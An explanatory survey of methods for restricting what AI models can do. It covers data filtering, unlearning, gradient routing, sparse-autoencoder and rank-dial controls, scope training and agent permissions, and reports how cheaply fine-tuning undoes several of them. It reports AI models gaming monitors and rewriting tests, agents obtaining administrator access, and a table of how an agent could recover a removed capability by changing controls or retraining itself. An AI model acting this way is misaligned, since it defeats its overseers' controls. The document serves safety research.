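The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. The longest test stopped at 10,000 steps, which may not be the point at which the filter fails.

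O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. This is a practical advantage because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents and don't expect that to reverse a safety measure.

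Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each one that a layperson could answer only with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, but when the prompt included the right abstract, both they and the unfiltered model did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

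O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper to give the model can also read it, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about misuse, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, where the agent itself may do the searching. Filtering the agent's training data would protect against that only if someone also limited what the agent could read, or if the missing capability were one a model can't pick up from a few pages.

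### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and reported their main result as a "compute slowdown". For the largest model, removing medical tokens slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for deleting whole medical documents.

The slowdown is *C*₁/*C*₂, where *C*₁ is the computing power used to pretrain a filtered model and *C*₂ is the smaller amount with which an unfiltered model reaches the same error when predicting medical text. Rathi and Radford estimated *C*₂ from a curve through the results of their unfiltered models of different sizes.

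The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Under the usual rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its data, the power needed grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, an ordinary model with about 22 million weights would predict medical text about as well as the token-filtered model, and one with about 330 million would match the document-filtered model.

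The multiples look so large partly because prediction error falls slowly as computing power rises. If ten times the computing power cut the error by 11%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one about 19% higher.

Models with either kind of filtering still scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine, though token filtering made them slightly worse at biology. Asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media all contribute. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models. However, Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages that filters miss.

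The slowdown compares two training runs that both start from scratch, so it does not measure how hard it is to restore medical knowledge to a filtered model. A filtered model already knows grammar, general facts and a good deal of biology, and fine-tuning it on medical articles builds on that knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately. Bringing the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level took about 13 times as many medical tokens after token removal as after unlearning, and only about 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Token removal therefore did more than 200 times better than document filtering on the slowdown, but only about nine times better on the number of medical tokens needed for relearning.

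### Undoing a filter for 80 dollars

Protein language models process sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as ordinary language models process text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, and their developers usually publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing viral proteins from the pretraining data would make the models safer.

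The researchers trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights and varied how much training data they left out. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries in the database. Their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. The filtered models got worse at predicting viral sequences, and the effect grew with model size, while their predictions for other proteins barely changed. Only the two largest models got significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

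Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the viral proteins they had withheld, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive ability to restore was the largest model's prediction of viral sequences, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. The cost rose with model size, and was three to six times as high for the largest model as for the one with 650 million weights. If that trend continues, a very large model might be expensive to restore, but nobody has trained one to find out.

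*Deep Ignorance* also calculates the cost of the attack. A single run of 10,000 steps takes close to 10 hours on a slightly newer chip and costs about 50 dollars.

### Durable or cheap to undo?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on medical articles. The largest model matched an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about the length of a novel. With token filtering instead of document filtering, the largest model needed 230,000 tokens.

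| Study | Subject left out | Largest model | Training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion weights | Over 10 times as much as after other safeguards; about $50 of chip time for the whole attack |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion weights | 1.5 times (documents) to 13 times (removed tokens) as much as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 of chip time |
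| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion weights | 100,000 tokens (documents) or 230,000 (tokens) |

These results are compatible. Filtering is usually more durable than other safeguards, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but the others cost so little to undo that ten times as much is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anybody with the equipment and skill for 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more for hardly any extra cost.

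Differences in the tests and the models may explain the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training the filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model had seen only about 20 billion tokens in pretraining and presumably didn't know much medicine, so matching it may mostly have required learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialised facts, in models almost seven times larger that had been trained on about 27 times as much text.

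O'Brien and colleagues hope that scarce data will make it hard for attackers to restore the filtered knowledge. WMDP reports a cost of over 200,000 dollars for its data sets and tests, which required paid experts and cover only fairly harmless knowledge. Working instructions for a weapon should be harder to collect. The 80-dollar figure leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because the sequences are public. Filtering is therefore probably most useful where good text on the subject is rare. Nobody has measured how the quality of an attacker's data affects the speed of relearning, so this remains a plausible guess.

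Glarou and Jaggi found a way to make unwanted knowledge harder to relearn. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Restoring medical knowledge to their largest model then took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. The advantage grew steadily with model size, from about three times at 113 million weights. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and the unwanted knowledge came back in every model they attacked.

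The difficulty of retraining also depends on who does it. An outsider who has the weights can fine-tune the model at leisure. An agent running on its developer's computers would first need access to its own weights and to chips that could train them. Getting that access would be a much bigger obstacle than the 80-dollar cost of retraining.

The developer's own later training may be the more realistic way for a filtered model to regain what filtering removed. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore dual-use biology, but Maiwald and colleagues found that permitted data could partly restore a filtered capability. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the original gap in its score on viral proteins, though it still trailed an unfiltered model that had the same extra training.

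### Does a model need to know a danger to refuse it?

A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, and some researchers worry that it will do so less well if its training data never covered the danger. If they are right, a model trained without text about poisons might try to help with a request that a model familiar with poisons would refuse.

Research on toxic text gives the worry some support. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make it harder to fine-tune them to behave harmfully.

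O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. Facts about how to enhance a virus are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, and it can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that filtering has done poorly on niche scientific topics too. They cite a test in which it failed on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suspect that success depends on details that developers rarely publish.

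Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to refuse common health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and was no more likely to refuse ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

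This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford think this is because telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones is easier than judging whether a sentence made of familiar words is toxic, so the model can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. If they are right, the model should also have trouble telling two unfamiliar subjects apart. In another test on very small models, those trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both could probably get a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it discuss migraines and refuse to discuss Ebola.

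The questions were also undisguised, of the kind ordinary people type into a search engine. This limitation may matter less for a filtered model, because it has little dangerous knowledge to reveal if it fails to refuse. It matters more when the user pastes in the dangerous text, because the model can then use that text. Circuit breaking worked on O'Brien's filtered models, which suggests that they could still be trained to recognise the subject, at least until somebody fine-tuned them.

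### These filters are blocklists

In all of these studies, the researchers start by choosing a subject to remove and keep everything else. Even *Deep Ignorance*, whose joint lead author Stephen Casper had written about passive scoping two years earlier, uses a blocklist of forbidden terms as the first stage of its filter. The studies therefore test how well developers can remove dangers they have thought of, but not whether restriction by default can remove those nobody has thought of, which is its main promise.

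With an allowlist, the developer would instead name the subjects the model should learn, and a classifier would admit only text that clearly belongs to them.

Protein language models are already trained on something close to an allowlist. They read only amino acid sequences, so nobody has to check whether they can write a persuasive email or break into a server. The filter on viral proteins is a blocklist inside that allowlist. The allowlist works because proteins are a self-contained subject that a model can learn without reading English. A chatbot for parcel customers needs to know customs rules and delivery times, but it also needs ordinary language, good manners and enough sense to follow a muddled complaint. Models learn those from text on all kinds of subjects. They also learn planning and deception from it, because these appear across many subjects, including in novels and history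 books.

The developer would also need enough text left after filtering. The common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text for each weight. If an allowlist kept 5% of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, the remaining 27.5 billion would be enough for a model with about 1.4 billion weights. Leading developers start from trillions of tokens, and 5% of 10 trillion would be enough for a model with 25 billion weights.

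Rathi and Radford came closest to testing such heavy cuts. They lowered their classifier's threshold in stages to remove more and more doubtful text, and found that aggressive filtering can make up for a poor classifier. Larger models still learned most of what they were supposed to from the remaining text, though heavier filtering lowered performance across the board. But making a medical classifier stricter only gives more assurance that the pages it admits are not medical, and it still admits pages about dangers that nobody has named.

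An allowlist, which keeps only wanted subjects, would make different mistakes from a blocklist, which removes listed ones. As an invented example, suppose the training data contains 10,000 dangerous documents, none of them on a wanted subject. A blocklist whose subjects cover 70% of those documents, with a classifier that catches 90% of the ones covered, would leave 3,700. An allowlist classifier that wrongly admits 5% of everything outside the wanted subjects would leave 500, but if it also wrongly rejected 20% of the wanted text, the model would lose a fifth of its useful data. An allowlist would be the better protection when the dangerous documents on subjects nobody thought to block outnumber those it wrongly admits.

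An allowlist would also let in stray passages on unwanted topics. If most educational web pages contain some medicine, a page that the classifier correctly admits for its geography will often contain medical text too. Token filtering deals with this when the unwanted share of a page is small. If the filter replaced most of a page with blank markers, the model would have little connected language left to learn from.

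Labelling also gets harder as models improve. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to label their data. They add that a classifier detects text about a subject, but some text that builds a capability may not mention that subject.

The hardest requirement is to show that unwanted capabilities do not grow out of approved text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and the evidence so far is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of viruses, the models stayed poor at those families and did not make up the loss by learning from the others. That result favours both kinds of filtering. But permitted data on non-viral proteins later restored part of the models' skill with viral mutations. Anthropic reports that Mythos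 Preview's hacking skills grew out of training in coding and reasoning, which suggests that the problem could be much worse for skills than for facts. An allowlist for a programming assistant would have to include programming, so the model might still learn to hack.

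## Restricting capabilities inside the model

A developer who filters the training data must decide what to leave out before pretraining starts, and changing that decision means training the model again. Other methods change the model itself, during or after training. Some remove an unwanted capability from the weights, so the model would have to learn it again. Some leave the knowledge in the weights but run the model in a way that cannot use it. Others only train the model to refuse. If a parcel company's chatbot gives no useful answer about nerve agents, its customers cannot tell which of these has happened, but the difference matters if somebody, or the system itself, tries to get the capability back.

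### Unlearning

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Unlearning takes a finished model and trains it to predict text from the forget domain badly while it goes on predicting everything else well. The usual objective combines two losses, and the algorithm looks for weights that minimise

*R* − λ*F*

where *R* is the loss on text from the retain domain, *F* is the loss on text from the forget domain, and λ sets how much forgetting counts.

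*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) reviews unlearning methods. The crudest, gradient ascent, leaves out *R* and only raises *F*. This loss has no upper limit, so the algorithm can keep raising it, damaging unrelated knowledge in the process. Most methods therefore keep *R*, or penalise the new model when its predictions on ordinary text differ from the original's. A popular alternative, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. It pushes the activations for dangerous text towards random noise.

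A model can meet this objective without losing the knowledge. In an invented example, λ is 1 and both losses start at 2. One change to the weights adds a small detector that scrambles the output whenever the text is about viruses. This raises *F* to 6 and *R* to 2.01, for a score of −3.99. Another change dismantles the model's knowledge of viruses, which also harms its knowledge of medicine. This raises *F* to 4 and *R* to 2.15, for a score of −1.85. The algorithm selects the detector because its score is lower, even though the detector is much easier to undo than the second change.

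RMU seems to work partly by masking knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of its effect comes from noise the altered model adds when it detects a harmful context, not from lost knowledge. They conclude that fine-tuning methods typically mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it largely untouched.

Further training quickly restores a capability that a model has been trained to forget. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, made it forget biology with the unlearning method RMU, and then fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology. After 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, it predicted biology as well as a model that had never been made to forget it. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 350 steps to reach the same level.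 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested another method, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. Barez and colleagues note that even a little harmless, unrelated text can be enough to restore a capability.

A model may recover a removed capability without further training. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts it was meant to keep. Removing more knowledge to prevent this could make the model's own code less secure, because a model that knows nothing about security holes may fail to avoid them.

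Barez and colleagues also suggest unlearning situational awareness, which is more closely tied to loss of control. Without it, a misaligned model would find it harder to behave well only during tests. They call for new methods to do this. Models quickly regain unlearned biology knowledge, which gives little reason to think current methods could do it. In most cases, current unlearning is more like training a model to refuse than removing the capability.

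### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

In ordinary training, each example adjusts nearly every weight a little, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread across the network and is hard to remove. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prevent this. The gradient is the list of adjustments, one for each weight, computed from an example. Gradient routing multiplies these adjustments by numbers the developer chooses for each example, usually 1 to let an adjustment through and 0 to block it. The developer can let virology texts adjust only certain weights, then delete those weights after training.

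Shilov and colleagues built a stricter version and used it on the same Wikipedia data. It handles text in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology pass through the whole network but adjust only the reserved weights.
- A sample of the other articles passes through with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles adjust everything, as in ordinary training.

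Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, and the weights reserved for it were a small part of each layer, such as 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. After the researchers deleted these weights, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. The method also made the model learn general knowledge about 6% more slowly. Restoring its biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for the model trained with the strictest filter, although it had kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than that model. Some of this resistance came from the model being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of the same general ability, it was no more resistant than the model trained with the weaker filter in the later stages of fine-tuning.

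The method helps most when the labels are wrong. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so about 144 million Spanish tokens could adjust any weight. After they deleted the reserved weights, the largest model, with 64 million weights, predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about a million Spanish tokens. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The researchers attribute this to absorption, in which unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusts the reserved weights once those weights have specialised in Spanish. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though leading models are thousands of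 times larger.

Absorption partly makes up for the passages that data filters miss, but only when those passages resemble the labelled text. If nobody has anticipated a danger, no weights are reserved to absorb it, so the method is still a blocklist, though one that tolerates some missed passages. A developer could in principle reverse the method by letting only approved text adjust the permanent weights and sending everything else to weights that will be deleted, but none of these studies tried this.

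Roland and colleagues extended routing to several subjects, so that one model could give different users different abilities. They trained a model of 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had its own removable module, about 6% of the size of the model. The modules can be switched on or off in any combination, so one training run yields 16 models. They compared five of these combinations with five separately filtered models and got similar results with a fifth as much training.

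The researchers also tried LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each subject. With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as the deletable modules, but the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active. LoRA also did much worse when only half the data was labelled. In that test, the model with its modules deleted predicted text on the forgotten subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for LoRA and for data filtering.

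Even 60% is far from ignorance. Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which it also learns from general text. Roland and colleagues also let half of the batches on forgotten subjects adjust the shared weights, because blocking all of them made the modules less useful. The gap between forgotten and retained subjects widened as models grew to 5 billion weights. But they tested it with an attack of half a million tokens, about 600 times smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Roland and colleagues also do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

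Deleting a module removes the capability from that copy of the model. A company that wants to offer virology to approved biologists must keep a full copy, in which switching off the module only makes the capability unreachable. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's contribution from zero to one, the model's ability in that module's subject returned to its ordinary level, with no effect on its general ability.

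### Deleting bad habits learned in reinforcement learning

The same idea can be applied to behaviour. Reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, which OpenAI counts among the causes of the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer can use a monitor to detect hacks and take away the reward for them, but the model may then learn the hacks that the monitor misses. In a simple example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a tiny model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the scoring gave it extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught "actually" but not "indeed", and with penalties the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

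The GRAFT method adds two sets of new weights to a trained model without changing the reward or the original weights. When the monitor flags an answer, only one of the new sets learns from it at double strength. Both sets learn from all other answers. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged answers.

Ward and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic puzzle with a model of 8 billion weights. The model must reach a target number using each of several given numbers once. It returns both its solution and the test that checks the solution, so it can cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only the crudest cheat, a test that always passes. With penalties, the model stopped using that cheat but removed the check on the puzzle's rules in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model used the crude cheat in up to 38% of answers while all its weights were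 active, and almost never cheated after some were deleted. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The other cheats never became established, probably because a model that already gets full reward from one cheat gains nothing from another.

Models trained with GRAFT often learn the intended task less well than models trained with penalties, and the method fails if the cheats the monitor misses are too different from the ones it catches. The monitors were simple rules with built-in blind spots, and Ward and colleagues did not measure how often such blind spots cause problems in practice.

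GRAFT probably changes a model's propensity more than its capability, since the original weights stay unchanged and presumably still hold the skill needed to write a fake test. But the change can hold even when a prompt tells the model to cheat. Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-weight model on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating. When told to cheat, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for both the untrained model and a model trained on the same records with the cheating removed. Each method was tested with only one training run. Ward and colleagues also note that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

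### Keeping only the features a task uses

Hernandez starts from a list of what to keep, as passive scoping requires, and uses a tool from research on how neural networks work. At any layer, a model's activations form a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

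*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*) and *h*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Here *h* is the original list, *z* is the long one and *h*′ is the rebuilt version. *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* accurately from few non-zero entries. The entries of *z* are called features, and many correspond to something a person would recognise, such as French text or the name of a drug.

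This makes a filter possible. The developer runs the model on examples of the wanted task and records which features become active. The filter then sets all other features to zero and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer. In a parcel chatbot, features for organic chemistry would stay off because no customer question in the examples had activated them. The developer would not have to list chemistry as a danger, so the filter would also block dangers that nobody had thought of.

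The filter can also block capabilities that customers need. Suppose a feature for rules about mailing live animals becomes active in one question out of 10,000, and the developer records features on 5,000 questions. There is about a 61% chance that the feature never appears and the filter blocks it. Recording more questions would reduce such losses but would also let in more features that the task doesn't need. The filter also keeps features for planning or for guessing what a person believes if ordinary customer service uses them.

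Hernandez found that these filters made models safer than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning did. Related work suggests that they could also make models considerably less capable. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that strengthens the features involved in refusing. The model resisted jailbreaks better, including ones spread over several messages, but it did worse on a range of standard tests, even with harmless inputs. The comparison is only indirect, because that method strengthens a few features instead of turning most of them off as a filter does.

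A filter like this makes a capability unreachable but does not change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the filter has the original model.

### A dial for the whole network

Rauba and colleagues also leave the capability in the weights, but they limit it with a single setting, *g*, that the company running the model can change for each request. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are grids of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, chosen so that *BA* is very close to *W*. They then use only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

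*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … , stopping after *g* terms,

where *b*₁ is the first column of *B*, *a*₁ is the first row of *A*, and so on. A tiny case shows what this does. Let *B* have the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), let *A* have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the input be (3, 4).

| Setting *g* | Rows of *W*(*g*) | Output for (3, 4) | Outputs the layer can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Only (0, 0) |
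| 1 | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (6, 6) | Any two equal numbers |
| 2 | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (10, 2) | Any two numbers |

At *g* = 1, no input can make this layer produce two different numbers. In that sense, a lower *g* prevents the model from doing some computations, however someone words the prompt. At a higher *g*, the model can do everything it can at a lower one.

Cutting terms from a finished model ruins it, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tuned the matrices first. At each training step, they adjusted the matrices to reduce the error at both the full setting and one random lower setting. They tested three small models on simple puzzles, such as finding a sequence of letters in a longer string. On that puzzle, Pythia-1B scored almost 100% at its full setting of 2,048 and 76% at 128. Llama-3.2-1B scored 97% at 128, a sixteenth of its full setting.

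Rauba and colleagues also tried raising the setting only when the model was unsure of its answer. With this rule, Pythia-1B averaged a setting of 291 and got 89% right. The rule avoids a lot of unnecessary capability on easy questions, but uncertainty is a poor guide to danger, since a difficult question about making a pathogen would probably raise the setting too. They allow for other signals, such as the user's role, which a safety system would need.

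The Llama result shows that a low setting does not reliably weaken a model. Rauba and colleagues also stress that a setting does not correspond to a subject. To weaken chosen subjects, they searched for combinations of layers to turn down. In a model with half a billion weights, some combinations weakened chemistry alone and others weakened both chemistry and biology, with little harm to the other subjects tested. This use of the dial is again a blocklist, because it restricts only the chosen subjects.

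Rauba and colleagues also tested the difference between a model refusing a task and being unable to do it. They trained Pythia-1B to judge whether brackets in a string were balanced, then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's activations. With *g* at 512 or above, the model refused, but the probe could still find the answer. At 64 or below, the probe did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that refusal hides an ability that a low setting disables, at least for one puzzle and one kind of probe. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or clever prompting may still recover the ability at a low setting. The operator can also restore the full model at any time by turning *g* back up.

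### Training a model to decline everything else

Companies that deploy chatbots mostly rely on a much simpler method, a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's messages. Delcourt and colleagues argue that a system prompt cannot guarantee that a chatbot keeps to its company's business. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) measured how often it fails. They chose some wanted tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and counted how often a model refused requests for anything else.

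They compared the prompt with several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from 2,048 wanted requests paired with good answers and 2,048 unwanted requests paired with a fixed refusal. Circuit breaking here scrambles the model's activations on unwanted requests and leaves them alone on wanted ones. The table gives some results for models that had to handle several wanted tasks at once.

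| Wanted tasks | Method | Wanted requests refused by mistake | Unwanted requests refused: kinds used in training | Unwanted requests refused: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying and writing text | System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Classifying and writing text | Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Maths and programming | System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Maths and programming | Circuit breaking | 16% | 100% | 96% |

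The last column matters most for restriction by default because it shows how the models handled requests that nobody planned for. With only a prompt, they answered more than half of these requests. Much larger open-weight models also often stray from their task when restricted only by a prompt. Training restricts models far better, but how well it covers new kinds of request depends on the training examples. Yunis and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning worked best when the unwanted examples were varied, and circuit breaking worked best when they were not. Using one after the other often kept the benefits of both.

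An allowlist of behaviour leaves the capability in the model, and it becomes more likely to fail at least once as the number of attempts grows. Rauba and colleagues calculate the chance that a behaviour with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* independent tries as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a refusal fails once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

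### If the system itself wants the capability

Most of this research assumes an attacker outside the system, such as a user with a jailbreak or somebody who has downloaded the weights. In active loss of control, the attacker would be the system itself, and its access is what matters. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July 2026.

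| What has happened to the capability | An agent that can act only through its usual outputs | An agent that can change the software it runs on | An agent that can also retrain its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to use it | Has it whenever the refusal gives way | Same | Same, and can train the refusal away |
| The capability is unreachable | Lacks it | Gets it back by changing a setting | Has no need to retrain |
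| The developer has removed it | Lacks it unless a document or tool supplies it | Lacks it unless it finds a full copy | Can relearn it with suitable data |

Refusal is weakest in misaligned systems, where people would need it most, because it is a trained propensity and a misaligned system's propensities have already gone wrong. A model that declines to write attack code for a customer might still write it to finish its own task. Mythos 5, for example, often attacked even when its answers acknowledged real harm. In a safety case, refusal training can support an argument that a model is trustworthy, but not an argument that it is unable to cause harm.

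Making a capability unreachable protects against an agent's own propensities as long as the agent cannot change the controls. A sparse-autoencoder filter, the dial and a switched-off module all depend on software outside the weights, so an ordinary chatbot could not undo them by itself, but a coding agent that maintains the company's servers might be able to. The developer can make this harder by keeping the controls and the full copy of the model on machines that the agent has no permission to use.

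A removed capability is the hardest for an agent to regain, because to relearn it the agent would have to secretly obtain its own weights, training data and chips. But an agent with internet access might not need to relearn it, since it could ask another model that still has the capability or download a tool that does the same job.

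## Restricting tools, permissions and places of use

Without changing a model's skills, developers can also limit what it can access. These limits require no retraining, and a company can apply them to a model that someone else built. They also help when removing a skill is not enough, since an agent without internet access cannot download a tool to replace that skill.

### Why start with reach

Stix and colleagues would prefer to base limits on capabilities, but they think policymakers cannot do so yet because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists persuasion, hacking and theory of mind, while the EU Code leaves these out and includes some behaviours, such as seeking power. Both documents mention autonomous replication and adaptation, but researchers dispute whether loss of control requires a system that can copy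 itself.

Nobody knows what level of a capability is too high. In late 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's closest threshold was for models that had already sped up AI development substantially. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control. Such thresholds also usually cover one capability at a time, although moderate levels of two capabilities might be more dangerous than a high level of one.

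Stix and colleagues therefore focus on an AI system's deployment context, its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and its permissions, all of which people outside the AI laboratories can decide today.

A system's deployment context is its task and the place where it works. A system that transcribes old documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They want deployers to check whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and to rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

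For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. Permissions then limit the affordances that remain. Permission to run any code is especially broad, because the system can act without the user knowing what code it is running. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

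They support this framework with argument but have not tested it. The reasoning is sound for any action that depends entirely on an affordance, but the framework cannot be used to estimate how much risk remains after the review.

### Permissions that follow the task

An administrator can usually set a clerk's permissions once and change them when the clerk changes jobs. An AI agent may do a dozen unrelated tasks in an afternoon, so permissions broad enough to cover all of them will be broader than any one task requires.

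The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, adapts the principle of least privilege to this problem. An agent should have only the access its current task requires, and that access should change with the task. Any expansion of access should require explicit authorisation and should not come from broad permissions granted at deployment.

Several parties have to enforce these restrictions. The agent's developer builds checks that run before each tool call, the company that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider supplies an isolated machine. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because someone who hijacks it could use unrestricted access to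 one to get around limits on the other.

Agencies in Singapore, the United States and China recommend least privilege for agents, and China's industry ministry advises never running them with administrator privileges. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, these recommendations were not yet enforceable rules.

### An assistant that moves a meeting

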